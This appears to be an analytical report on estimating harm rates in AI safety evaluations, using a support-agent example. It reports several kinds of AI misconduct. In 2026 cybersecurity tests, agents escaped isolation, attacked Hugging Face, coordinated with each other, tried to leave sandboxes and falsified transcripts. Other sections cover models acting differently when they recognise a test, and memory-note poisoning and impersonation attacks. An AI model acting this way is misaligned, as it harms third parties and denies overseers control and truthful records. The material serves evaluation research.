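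How often incidents occur is the hardest thing to estimate from incident reports. Twelve published leaks could have come from 100,000 uses or from a billion, and the reports seldom include the total. Many attacks also go undetected. If these differ from the detected ones, for example because skilled attackers leave fewer traces, the reports will be biased, and collecting more of them won't correct the bias. Incident databases in fields such as aviation and healthcare often include near misses as well as harm, which gives analysts more cases to work with.

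Developers of open-weight models have no logs of use, but investigators can still monitor criminal forums, interview the people involved or study leaked chats. These methods can show that a certain kind of misuse exists, but not what share of all use it makes up.

Surveys of practitioners can correct assumptions about an attacker's access. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compares the attacks that researchers study with survey answers from 271 people who build or run AI systems, and finds that research often assumes the attacker has too much access. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, which means corrupting a model's training data, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the data. Fewer than 11% of respondents said that 10% to 30% of their data came from public sources, where an outsider could tamper with it.

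Research and practice also differ in the number of queries. Of 40 papers on copying a model by querying it, 25 described attacks that needed between 100 and 100,000 queries. Only about 12% of respondents had a limit in that range. More commonly, outsiders could send no queries, fewer than 100, or as many as they liked. An evaluator who gives her testers 10,000 queries should therefore check whether the product has a limit.

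The survey relies on what people reported about their own systems in the spring and summer of 2023, and most respondents were in Europe and North America. The paper calls the result a momentary picture that researchers should keep monitoring. The survey also shows only what outsiders could do, and a system that accepts unlimited queries may never receive a hostile one.

### Public benchmarks and ordinary use

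Evaluators who have no records of real use often use a public list of harmful prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures how closely two popular lists, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Kaur scored the similarity of prompts in two ways. One compares texts by the words they share and gives more weight to unusual words. The other uses a small neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

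| | Shared words | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts compared with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts compared with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts resemble each other over three times as much as they resemble real queries. Some of this gap is expected, since requests on one theme will resemble each other more than they resemble a sample of everything people ask. More surprisingly, on other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so an evaluator can't assume that using both benchmarks brings her closer to deployment.

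Kaur acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because the real queries represent ordinary use and the benchmarks are meant to represent attacks. A good list of attacks could closely match what attackers send and still be very unlike ordinary use. To check whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, researchers would need a large collection of them, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur thinks building one should take priority over making the benchmarks longer. The result gives the support agent's evaluator a reason not to read a benchmark score as a harm rate, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks contain the wrong attacks.

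### Reweighting test results

If an evaluator knows how the mix of requests in her test differs from the mix in deployment, she can correct for the difference without running the test again. Write *P*(*z*) for the share of the test that consists of requests of kind *z*, and *Q*(*z*) for the share she expects in deployment. Each test request gets the weight

*r*(*z*) = *Q*(*z*) / *P*(*z*),

so a kind that is twice as common in deployment as in the test counts double. If *y*ᵢ is 1 when request *i* caused a leak and 0 when it didn't, the corrected rate is

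Σ *r*(*z*ᵢ) *y*ᵢ / Σ *r*(*z*ᵢ).

Suppose the support agent's 10,000 test attempts were of two kinds. In half of them the testers simply asked for another customer's details, and 10 of these 5,000 attempts succeeded. In the other half they pretended to be the customer, and 90 succeeded. The overall success rate is 1%. If incident reports suggest that 90% of real attackers simply ask, plain requests get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and impersonations get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The corrected success rate is

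(1.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90) / (1.8 × 5,000 + 0.2 × 5,000) = 0.36%.

The high-attack scenario would then bring 3.6 expected leaks in 100,000 requests instead of ten. That is still above the company's limit of two.

Reweighting can't help with a kind of request that nobody tested. Suppose 5% of real attackers upload a document with hidden instructions, and no tester tried this. Then *P*(*z*) is zero, so the weight is undefined and there are no results to reweight. The success rate of these attacks could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the other 95% of attacks succeed 0.36% of the time, the overall rate is between 0.34% and 5.3%, or 3 to 53 leaks in the high-attack scenario. The evaluator can narrow that range only by testing the new attack.

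A method from August 2026 combines reweighting with cheap automatic scores. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, start from the problem that reliable verdicts are expensive, while a language model can score every reply for very little. Their estimate is

weighted rate in checked replies − β × (weighted score of checked replies − weighted score of all replies).

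The number β reflects how closely the automatic scores track the reliable verdicts. Suppose specialists check 1,000 of the 10,000 replies and find a weighted leak rate of 0.8%. After weighting, an automatic judge flags 3% of the checked replies but only 2% of all replies, so the specialists happened to get a batch that looked more suspicious than the full set. If β is 0.4, the estimate falls to 0.8% − 0.4 × 1% = 0.4%. The estimate can still be sound if the judge is badly biased, because the formula uses only the difference between the judge's two averages.

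For the deployment-weighted version, Zhang and colleagues assume that every kind of request in deployment also occurs in the test, that the weights are known and never extremely large, and that the model behaves the same way on each kind of request in the test and in deployment. They prove that the method works under these conditions, but their experiments cover only a related estimator, which measures accuracy separately for each kind of question. Across eight benchmarks, that estimator's average squared error was about 5.5 times smaller than the error from using the reliable verdicts alone.

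The support agent's evaluator doesn't know the weights, so she would have to calculate a result for each scenario. The assumption about behaviour is also doubtful, because "pretends to be the customer" covers both a bored tester with an invented name and a fraudster with a stolen bank statement, and the agent may respond to them differently.

### When one item carries most of the weight

Reweighting also makes a test less informative, because some results count for more than others. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*,

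(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals the actual number of results when all weights are equal. With the support agent's weights of 1.8 and 0.2, it is about 6,100, so the corrected rate is roughly as precise as an unweighted rate from 6,100 attempts.

The loss can be much larger. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 24 language models refuse to help people gain power or take it from others. Some of its analyses weighted each model by its share of a month's requests on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. One model, gpt-5.6-luna, received 40% of the weight, and the effective number of models fell from 24 to 5.3. By the formula above, when one model has a 40% share, the effective number can't exceed about 5.7, even if the other 23 divide the rest equally.

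Most of the biases Martorell and colleagues found held up under the weights, but one weighted result depended largely on a single model. The weighted figures suggested that models refuse requests to take power from others more often in Hindi and French than in English. That difference largely disappeared when they left out gpt-5.6-luna.

These weights apply to models, not to kinds of request, so they don't make the test a sample of what people ask. Martorell and colleagues also call OpenRouter traffic an imperfect proxy for use, because its users are mostly developers and most people reach models through applications such as ChatGPT. A company's own logs can be skewed in the same way. If one business client sends 40% of the support agent's requests, the logs largely reflect that client's customers.

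### Updating the scenarios after release

Once the agent is in use, the evaluator can revise her probabilities with Bayes' theorem. She multiplies each scenario's probability by how likely the observed events would be if that scenario were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the agent handles 20,000 requests without a leak. In the low-attack scenario, with one leak per million requests, the chance of this is about 98%. In the high-attack scenario, with one per 10,000, it is about 13.5%. The new probability of the high-attack scenario is

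(0.1 × 0.135) / (0.1 × 0.135 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 1.5%.

She can also look for attempts, whether or not they succeed. Suppose she reads 1,000 logged requests and finds five deliberate attempts to get another customer's data. She would expect 0.1 attempts in 1,000 requests under the low-attack scenario and ten under the high-attack scenario. Five attempts are about 500,000 times as likely under the high-attack scenario, so finding them raises that scenario's probability from 10% to over 99.9%.

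The table shows what different observations would do to the original 10%.

| Observation | Probability of the high-attack scenario |
|---|---|
| 1,000 requests, no leak | 9.1% |
| 20,000 requests, no leak | 1.5% |
| 1,000 requests, no attempts | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 requests, two attempts | 5% |
| 1,000 requests, three attempts | 85% |
| 1,000 requests, five attempts | Over 99.9% |

In the high-attack scenario, she should expect ten attempts in 1,000 requests but only one leak in 10,000. Seeing no attempts in 1,000 requests therefore almost rules out that scenario, while seeing no leaks barely changes her view.

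The absence of leaks may also mean either that few people are attacking or that many are attacking and failing. The 1.5% figure is based on attempts succeeding 1% of the time. If real attackers are less skilled than her testers and succeed only 0.1% of the time, 20,000 requests without a leak would lower the probability of the high-attack scenario only to about 8%. The customers' data would be safer than she thought, but she would have learned little about how many attackers there are, and those attackers may improve.

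Both kinds of record depend on what the company notices. If it overlooks half of all leaks, 20,000 requests without a known leak would lower the probability of the high-attack scenario to 4% instead of 1.5%. When counting attempts, false alarms can be more serious than oversights. A customer who asks for his wife's phone number may be stalking her or may have a new phone. If a program that flags suspicious requests also wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary ones, the low-attack scenario predicts about five flags in 1,000 requests, and the high-attack scenario predicts about 15. Five flags would now *lower* the probability of the high-attack scenario, to about 0.1%. Someone has to read the flagged requests before counting them as attempts.

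The drawback of reading these records is that it exposes customers' conversations to the company's staff. Goldstein and Sastry suggest varying the amount of monitoring, such as by watching unverified users more closely than verified ones. An evaluator who uses such logs has to correct for the difference, or the share of attempts will look higher than it is, because the company looked hardest where it expected to find them.

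### When neither scenario is right

A probability above 99.9% for the high-attack scenario means that a hostile share of 1% explains the records far better than a share of 0.01% does. It doesn't show that 1% of requests are hostile, because Bayes' theorem can only move probability between the scenarios on the list. Five attempts in 1,000 suggest a share of 0.5%, which isn't on the list.

Suppose she had included a medium scenario from the start, with a hostile share of 0.5% and a probability of 5%, and had given the low-attack scenario 85% and the high-attack one 10%. After five attempts in 1,000 requests, the medium scenario would have a probability of about 70% and the high-attack scenario about 30%. She would expect 6.5 leaks in 100,000 requests instead of ten. Both numbers break the company's rule, but the difference would matter to a company deciding how many staff it needs to handle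 leaks.

The true share may also change. People may test the agent's limits in the first week and then lose interest, or attackers may change their methods once they know the agent better. Goldstein and Sastry warn that observed use of one system may not carry over to later systems or periods, because intentions and capabilities change. The evaluator should therefore calculate the share of attempts separately for each week and each group of users before combining them, since a steady 0.5% and a rise from 0 to 1% can produce the same overall share.

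### Scoring forecasts and deciding when to revise

Once records exist, the company can also check how accurate the evaluator's forecasts were. This is worthwhile because forecasting has a mixed track record. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers. In most of the papers, the forecasts had a success rate below 50%.

A simple score for a forecast rate is the factor by which it was wrong. OpenAI's researchers used a symmetric version, in which predicting twice the true rate is as bad as predicting half of it. They compared replay with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Replay had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. An elaborate forecast of use should have to be more accurate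 than this simple assumption, and it may not be when rates change little.

The evaluator's average forecast for the hostile share was 0.109%. If the logs show 0.5%, she was wrong by a factor of about 4.6. But this factor ignores the uncertainty she stated, and it is undefined when the logs contain no attempts. A *logarithmic score*, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, avoids both problems. With her two scenarios, the probability of exactly five attempts in 1,000 requests was about 0.4%. With the medium scenario added, it was 1.3%, so that version would score better. As with calibration, one result proves little, so the company should keep the scores from every release.

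As with the threshold for the test, she should decide in advance which observations will make her revise the threat model. In the table of updates, two confirmed attempts in the first 1,000 requests leave the probability of the high-attack scenario below 19%, the level at which the company's rule forbids a release, but a third raises it far above that. She can therefore write on the sheet that after three confirmed attempts the company will restrict access while she investigates.

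Some observations call for a new threat model instead of new probabilities. If she found 50 attempts in 1,000 requests, the calculation would give the high-attack scenario a probability near 1, even though that scenario predicts only ten. A single leak from an ordinary request would contradict the sheet's assumption that such leaks never happen. If she finds an attack that her testers never tried, or a kind of attacker missing from the sheet, the test results don't cover part of real use. She should also revise the sheet when a new group of customers arrives, as she would for a new tool, without waiting for an incident.

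When an evaluator adds a scenario because of what she found in the logs, it will fit those logs well, since she designed it to. She should judge it by how well it predicts the next 1,000 requests.

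## When attackers and the tested model react to the evaluation

Records of past use help the evaluator only if future users behave like past ones. Attackers have reason to change their behavior, because they repeat what works and give up on what fails. The tested model may also behave differently if it can tell a test from real use. In either case, the evaluator can't treat deployment as a fixed distribution to estimate.

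### Attackers move to whatever works

Suppose the support agent faces attacks of types A, B and C, which succeed 0.1%, 0.1% and 5% of the time. In past traffic, 49% of attacks were type A, 49% were type B and 2% were type C. The average success rate is

0.49 × 0.1% + 0.49 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2%.

If every attacker switches to type C, the rate rises to 5%, even though the agent hasn't changed. At the evaluator's average hostile share of 0.109%, 100,000 requests include 109 attacks, so the expected number of leaks rises from 0.2 to about 5.5, well over the company's limit of two.

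Weighting by past traffic can also make the wrong system look safer. Suppose a second version of the agent fails against 0.5% of attacks of every type. Its failure rate weighted by past traffic is more than twice the first version's, but once attackers have discovered type C, its failure rate is a tenth of the first version's.

The history of malware gives some reason to expect attackers to switch methods. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) recounts how early antivirus programs inspected the contents of files, so malware writers disguised the contents. Defenders then began running suspicious programs in isolated environments to see what they did. Malware writers responded with programs that check for such an environment and behave harmlessly inside it.

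Not every attacker will switch to type C, which may need a skill or a document that most people lack. The 5% is therefore an upper limit for these three types, but not for attacks in general, because somebody may invent a fourth.

If a threat model is read as a description, a mix of 49%, 49% and 2% can be right on release day and wrong three months later. The evaluator would do better to describe how attackers respond, for example "within three months, most attackers will use the type that works best". That claim can also be right or wrong, but it implies a different mix for each system, so she can't copy the mix from another product's logs.

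On the subjective reading, she can assign a probability to the switch. If she thinks either all attackers will switch or none will, the company's rule allows the release as long as the probability of a switch is below about 34%. But she can no longer treat the requests as exchangeable, because she expects type C to become more common over time.

If the old mix is read as a stipulation, it is still a clear instruction to the testers, and 0.2% is still an accurate report of what happened under it. But the assumption linking the test to deployment fails. She could instead stipulate the worst case, where every attacker uses the most successful type, which gives 5%.

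### When the model recognises the test

Aonzo and colleagues don't claim that AI agents are malware. Their argument is that if a system can observe the conditions of its evaluation, those conditions become part of its input and can change its behaviour. A model's ability to tell that it is in a test is called *evaluation awareness*. Write *d* for the share of tests that the model recognises, *h* for its harm rate when it takes a situation to be real, and *g* for its harm rate when it recognises a test. Then

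observed harm rate = (1 − *d*) × *h* + *d* × *g*.

Suppose the model recognises 90% of tests and never causes harm in those, so *g* is zero. If *h* is 1%, the evaluator observes a harm rate of 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%. She could recover the true rate by dividing by 1 − *d*, but small errors in *d* can change the estimate greatly. An observed rate of 0.1% implies a true rate of 0.5% if the model recognises 80% of tests, and 10% if it recognises 99%.

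Finding no harm is also weaker evidence when the model can recognise tests. If 3,000 independent tests produce no harm, the evaluator can usually say with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below about 0.1%. If the model recognised 2,700 of them as tests, only the other 300 count, which raises the limit to about 1%, and the evaluator doesn't know which 300 they are.

*Capability evaluations*, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, are less exposed to this problem than *alignment evaluations*, which test when it would try. *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) explains that an evaluator can train the model on the task she wants to measure, which should remove deliberate failure. This doesn't work for alignment, because once a model has been trained to do something, the evaluator can no longer tell whether it would have done it unprompted.

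The same essay argues that evaluators can't count on fooling a sufficiently cautious model. Such a model could assume that every situation is a test until it sees evidence that no evaluator could fake. The essay's example is the factors of a particular very large number, which are easy to check but too hard for any evaluator to find and put in a test. This argument concerns what a strategic model could do and doesn't estimate *d* for any existing model.

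### Rewriting tests to look like real use

One way to study evaluation awareness is to change how much a prompt looks like a test and see whether the answers change. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) did this with 371 role-playing prompts. They scored each prompt with a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity, here to classify whether a prompt looks like a test or like real use. Another model rewrote each prompt in seven ways to make it more natural, and the researchers kept the version that scored most like real use, or the original if no rewrite scored better. They then gave the original and selected prompts to six models, and a panel of language models labelled every answer honest, deceptive or a refusal.

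| | Average change after rewriting, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | −25.5 |
| Honest answers | +12.6 |
| Refusals | +12.8 |

The models behaved better on prompts that looked more like real use. The paper opens by warning that benchmarks overestimate how trustworthy models are, but in this experiment the original prompts made the models look less trustworthy. Deception fell by 39 points for Llama 3.3 70B, whose internal activity the probe reads, and by a statistically insignificant 2.7 points for the smallest model.

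The rewriting only partly worked. The probe classified 26.4% of the rewritten prompts as real use, up from 14.8% before, so most still looked like tests.

A more serious problem is that rewriting may have changed the task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who wants to spread false rumours about a colleague. In the rewritten version, a user competing with that colleague for a promotion asks for advice on making her look bad. Xiong and colleagues checked all the rewrites by hand and judged that they kept the original intent. But a model isn't being dishonest when it plays a character who lies, whereas it does harm if it helps a real person spread rumours. Some of the fall in deception may reflect that difference instead of evaluation awareness.

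The six models are also more than a year old. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a "realism win rate" for audits of newer models. It measures how easily the audit transcripts can be told apart from real use.

### Tests that were not isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had reached real systems. The tests rested on the assumption that the models' actions would stay inside the test.

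OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in an internal evaluation got into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers the same attack. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor to work at OpenAI for six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, but there was so much text that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they say these agents are often unreliable.

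After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first review had missed.

| Developer | What the evaluators assumed | What proved false |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents could not reach the internet | They reached it and attacked Hugging Face |
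| OpenAI | Each agent worked alone | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| OpenAI | The tasks were possible | Many of the agents involved had tasks that were impossible as set |
| OpenAI | Transcripts showed what the agents did | Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated |
| Anthropic | The models had no internet access, as their instructions stated | A configuration error had left it open |
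| Anthropic | The target company was fictional | A real company had almost the same name |
| Anthropic | A model could abandon its task | In the January incident, the command to stop didn't work |

The support agent's sheet would label "no internet access" a fact, but nobody had confirmed it in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution. It also wants them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the connection is open. A model that is told "You do not have internet access" and discovers that this is false may doubt whether anything it sees is real.

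OpenAI's agents knew that they were in an evaluation and still behaved badly. They believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers, though OpenAI's version did not. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The value of *g* in the formula for evaluation awareness was far from zero.

Anthropic's models made a different mistake, and the company has since revised its explanation. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently taken real systems for part of a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. It now also blames two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its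 surroundings are real, and a reckless willingness to keep going when this could cause harm.

The investigators replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5 until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. It acted against the target in about 69% of replays, and in 67% when the investigators added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firm message from the operator cut it to zero. Making a test look more real would therefore have changed little for Opus 4.7, and the evaluator would have had to vary what the model was told about permission.

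### Do alignment assessments predict real behaviour?

Anthropic argues that its assessments distinguish better models from worse ones. It simulated the incidents and ran newer models through the simulations. In one simulation, the task could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system. In another, a model couldn't finish an ordinary technical job without trying to escape its sandbox.

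| Model | Runs with severe harm | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic also says that earlier assessments had found milder forms of both faults, including a hint about Mythos 5. The company had made two versions of the model and trained only one to accept failure when a task was impossible. The other version scored slightly worse on alignment, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs and employees found that version more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers that choice a mistake.

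OpenAI argues that the conditions of its test exaggerated the danger. It built a new test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses in production. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about a company's internal use of its models, which may not include the same protections.

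Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested a cybersecurity task that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It calls building tests that represent behaviour in deployment an open research problem. An August 2026 risk report had already raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

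In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, questions whether the company would ever have found the incidents without OpenAI's disclosure. The office also complains that the earliest went unnoticed for about three months. The January incident, which the letter doesn't mention, went unnoticed for about seven months.

The percentages in the table are hard to apply to deployment. An AI auditor adjusted each simulation to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic thinks a fixed test would give lower figures. The company also doesn't know how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions occur in real use, so the 82% can't be turned into a harm rate.

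In every run with severe harm, the model had stated that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 stated that the whole environment was fake in 76% of its runs with severe harm. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. The models did severe harm only when they had said, correctly, that they were in a test, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that models behave well when they recognise one.

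An optimist could conclude that these models would be harmless in real use. That follows only if they never mistake real use for a test. Suppose a model causes harm in 0.1% of situations that it takes to be real and 30% of those that it takes to be fake. If it mistakes 1% of real situations for tests, its harm rate in deployment is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30% ≈ 0.4%,

about four times what the optimist expects. Mythos 5 made this mistake with real systems. Anthropic suspects that its models may lean towards it because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

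The large gap between Mythos 5 and its successors is probably informative, since it appears in several kinds of test. Anthropic has reservations about how precisely these tests rank its models. The percentages are also a poor guide to how often the models would cause harm after release.

Aonzo and colleagues draw on the experience of malware analysts to recommend that evaluators run the same task in several set-ups and report the worst result, treat a model's attempts to examine its surroundings as a warning sign, and repeat the tests at unpredictable times after release. They argue by analogy and report no new experiments. But varying the set-up requires few extra resources, and a large difference in results between set-ups would show that at least one of them is unrepresentative.

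### Misbehaviour that spreads after release

A model can pass an honest test and its behaviour can still change in deployment, even if nobody retrains it. Many copies, or *instances*, of a model run at the same time, and they may share files, notes or messages. If one instance starts to misbehave and leaves a trace that others read, the behaviour can spread.

Suppose the company lets the support agent save notes for later conversations. An attacker persuades one instance that anyone who gives a certain phrase has passed the identity check, and the instance saves this as a rule. Later instances read the note and follow it. An evaluator would normally wipe the notes between trials to keep the trials independent, but then she would never see this happen.

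A simple model shows what her test leaves out. Let *R* be the average number of further conversations that each affected conversation corrupts. If *R* is below 1, each original failure leads on average to a total of

1 / (1 − *R*)

affected conversations, counting the first. Suppose an original failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations. In 1,000 isolated trials, the evaluator has about a 10% chance of seeing even one. In 100,000 real conversations she should expect ten original failures, which become 20 affected conversations if *R* is 0.5 and 100 if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the failure can keep spreading until someone intervenes or it runs out of conversations to affect. Isolated trials can measure how often failures start, but they carry no information about *R*.

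The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that agents can influence each other in this way, though it happened in a test with reduced safeguards. More than 50 agents joined in within a few hours of the first message on the agents' main message board. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from other agents as one of the causes of the incident. One agent paused because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, but it carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

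Anthropic found no coordination between instances in its four incidents, but it is adding multi-agent tests, impossible tasks and runs of thousands of steps. The support agent's evaluator could run a small test of this kind by leaving the notes in place for part of her evaluation, planting a false rule in one of them, and counting how many later conversations follow it. That would give her a first estimate of *R* before release, although real customers may give the rule more chances to spread than her testers do.

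## What a test result supports under a given threat model

In the first test, 1% of attempts on the support agent succeeded. Suppose the company tightens the identity check, and the testers then make 300 independent attempts on the new version without a leak. The evaluator can't conclude that attempts never succeed, because if each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, all 300 would still fail about 74% of the time.

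She can rule out high rates, though. If *p* is the true success rate, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the new agent has no successes in 300 attempts, the 95% *upper confidence bound* on its success rate is 0.99%, roughly the old agent's rate. For *n* attempts without a success, 3/*n* is a good approximation to this bound. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, gives the number of clean trials needed for three bounds: 29 for a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Lowering the bound tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many trials. The framework also warns that a bound is not a measurement. The 300 clean attempts are compatible with a success rate of either 0.9% or zero.

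The evaluator's sheet required a success rate below 1.8%, so the new version passes. If she had prepared for the high-attack scenario, where the limit was 0.2%, she would have needed 1,497 attempts with no successes.

### When 300 attempts count as fewer

The formula assumes that every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution. This is doubtful here because the sheet lets testers read each reply and adapt the next message. Kaur counts a hundred messages from one expert as a single trial when each message is shaped by the reply to the last. If the 300 messages were 30 conversations of ten, the evaluator has 30 trials and her bound is 9.5% per conversation. She can't turn that into a rate per message without assuming how each message affects the next.

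Prepared lists have a similar problem. Suppose the testers wrote 12 scripts and made 25 variations of each. An agent that resists one variation will probably resist the others, so the later ones add less information. With *m* variations per script and a correlation of ρ between their results, the usual correction divides the number of attempts by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4 and the 300 attempts count as about 88 independent ones. Kaur warns against putting 88 into the formula for the bound, which would give 3.3%, and recommends a model in which the success rate varies from script to script. The beta-binomial, a standard model of this kind, gives a bound of about 2.0%. That is above the 1.8% limit, so the agent would no longer pass, even though no tester obtained a leak.

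Scoring errors also weaken a clean result. If the program that searches for leaks misses one in five, 300 attempts without a detected leak put the *detected* rate below 0.99%. The bound on the true rate is 0.99% / 0.8, or 1.24%.

It also matters whether the evaluator counts prompts or answers. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that produce harmful cases. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is the rate that matters most to users because they receive answers.

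### Confidence is not a probability

The 95% describes the procedure for calculating the bound. If evaluators use it for many agents, the bound will be at or above the agent's true success rate at least 95% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular agent's rate is below 1%. To calculate that probability, the evaluator needs a prior for the rate, an approach that *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies to safety-critical software.

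Suppose the evaluator has seen many fixes that fixed nothing. She gives a 90% probability that the tightened check made no difference and the success rate is still 1%, and a 10% probability that it cut the rate to 0.1%. A clean run of 300 has a 4.9% chance in the first case and a 74% chance in the second. The probability that the rate is still 1% becomes

(0.9 × 0.049) / (0.9 × 0.049 + 0.1 × 0.74) ≈ 37%.

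So she has 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, but assigns that same claim a 63% probability. Both figures are correct. A colleague who thought before the test that the fix had an even chance of working would put the probability at about 94%.

An evaluator who can't defend a whole prior may be able to defend part of one. Suppose she will commit only to a 10% probability that the failure rate is 0.1% or lower. *Conservative Bayesian inference* updates every prior that fits this statement on the test results and reports the least favourable conclusion. Here the least favourable prior puts the 10% at exactly 0.1% and the other 90% just above 1%, which again gives a 63% probability that the rate is at most 1%. This applies the idea of a set of distributions to the agent's failure rate instead of its users. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference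 Problems* (2025) points out that no prior is conservative in general, because which prior gives the least favourable conclusion depends on the observations, the statistical model and the claim.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, when trials may depend on each other and the earlier evidence is weak, each further success can make a conservative assessor *more* doubtful. The successes are also consistent with a system that falls just short of the required standard, and the earlier evidence is too weak to rule that out. The paper recommends gathering enough other evidence before the test starts.

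### Linking the test to deployment

Everything so far concerns attempts like the testers'. Kaur argues that a clean test alone places no limit on harm in deployment. An agent could fail only on one group of requests that hardly ever occurs in the test but makes up nearly all of deployment. The test would then almost certainly be clean, but nearly every real use would end in harm. To rule this out, the evaluator needs a linking assumption.

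A simple one limits how much more common anything can be in deployment. As before, *P*(*z*) is the share of the test that consists of requests of kind *z*, and *Q*(*z*) is its share in deployment. Let *h*(*z*) be the chance that such a request causes harm. If *Q*(*z*) is never more than *k* times *P*(*z*), then

deployment harm rate = Σ *Q*(*z*) *h*(*z*) ≤ Σ *k* *P*(*z*) *h*(*z*) = *k* × test harm rate.

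In the earlier example, half of the test attempts were plain requests for another customer's details, and the incident reports suggested that 90% of real attackers make such requests. Impersonations were less common in deployment than in the test, so *k* comes from the plain requests and is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The bound on real attackers' success is therefore 1.8 × 0.99%, or about 1.8%, which only just meets the company's limit.

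Unlike reweighting, this doesn't require her to know the mix of real attacks. She only needs a ceiling, *k*, on how many times more common a request is among real attacks than in the test, and it must hold for every kind of request that the agent might treat differently. If impersonations backed by a stolen bank statement made up 1 in 1,000 test attempts and make up 1 in 10 real ones, *k* is 100 and the bound is 99%. If the test included none of them, no finite *k* is large enough. The inequality also assumes that the agent treats a request the same way in the test and in deployment, which fails if it recognises the test.

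The test also contained no ordinary requests, so *P*(*z*) is zero for them, and the clean run supports no conclusion about leaks that happen without an attacker.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses a link that copes with untested requests. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest gap between the shares they give to any group of requests. If that distance is at most τ, and each request either causes harm or doesn't, then

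deployment harm rate ≤ test harm rate + τ.

Suppose 5% of real attackers use a method that nobody tested and the rest behave like the testers. Then τ is 5%, and the bound is about 6%. This link is weak because it adds τ to the test bound instead of multiplying the bound by a factor. To show that a harm occurs less than once in 100,000 uses, an evaluator would have to match deployment to within 1 in 100,000, which is hopeless before release.

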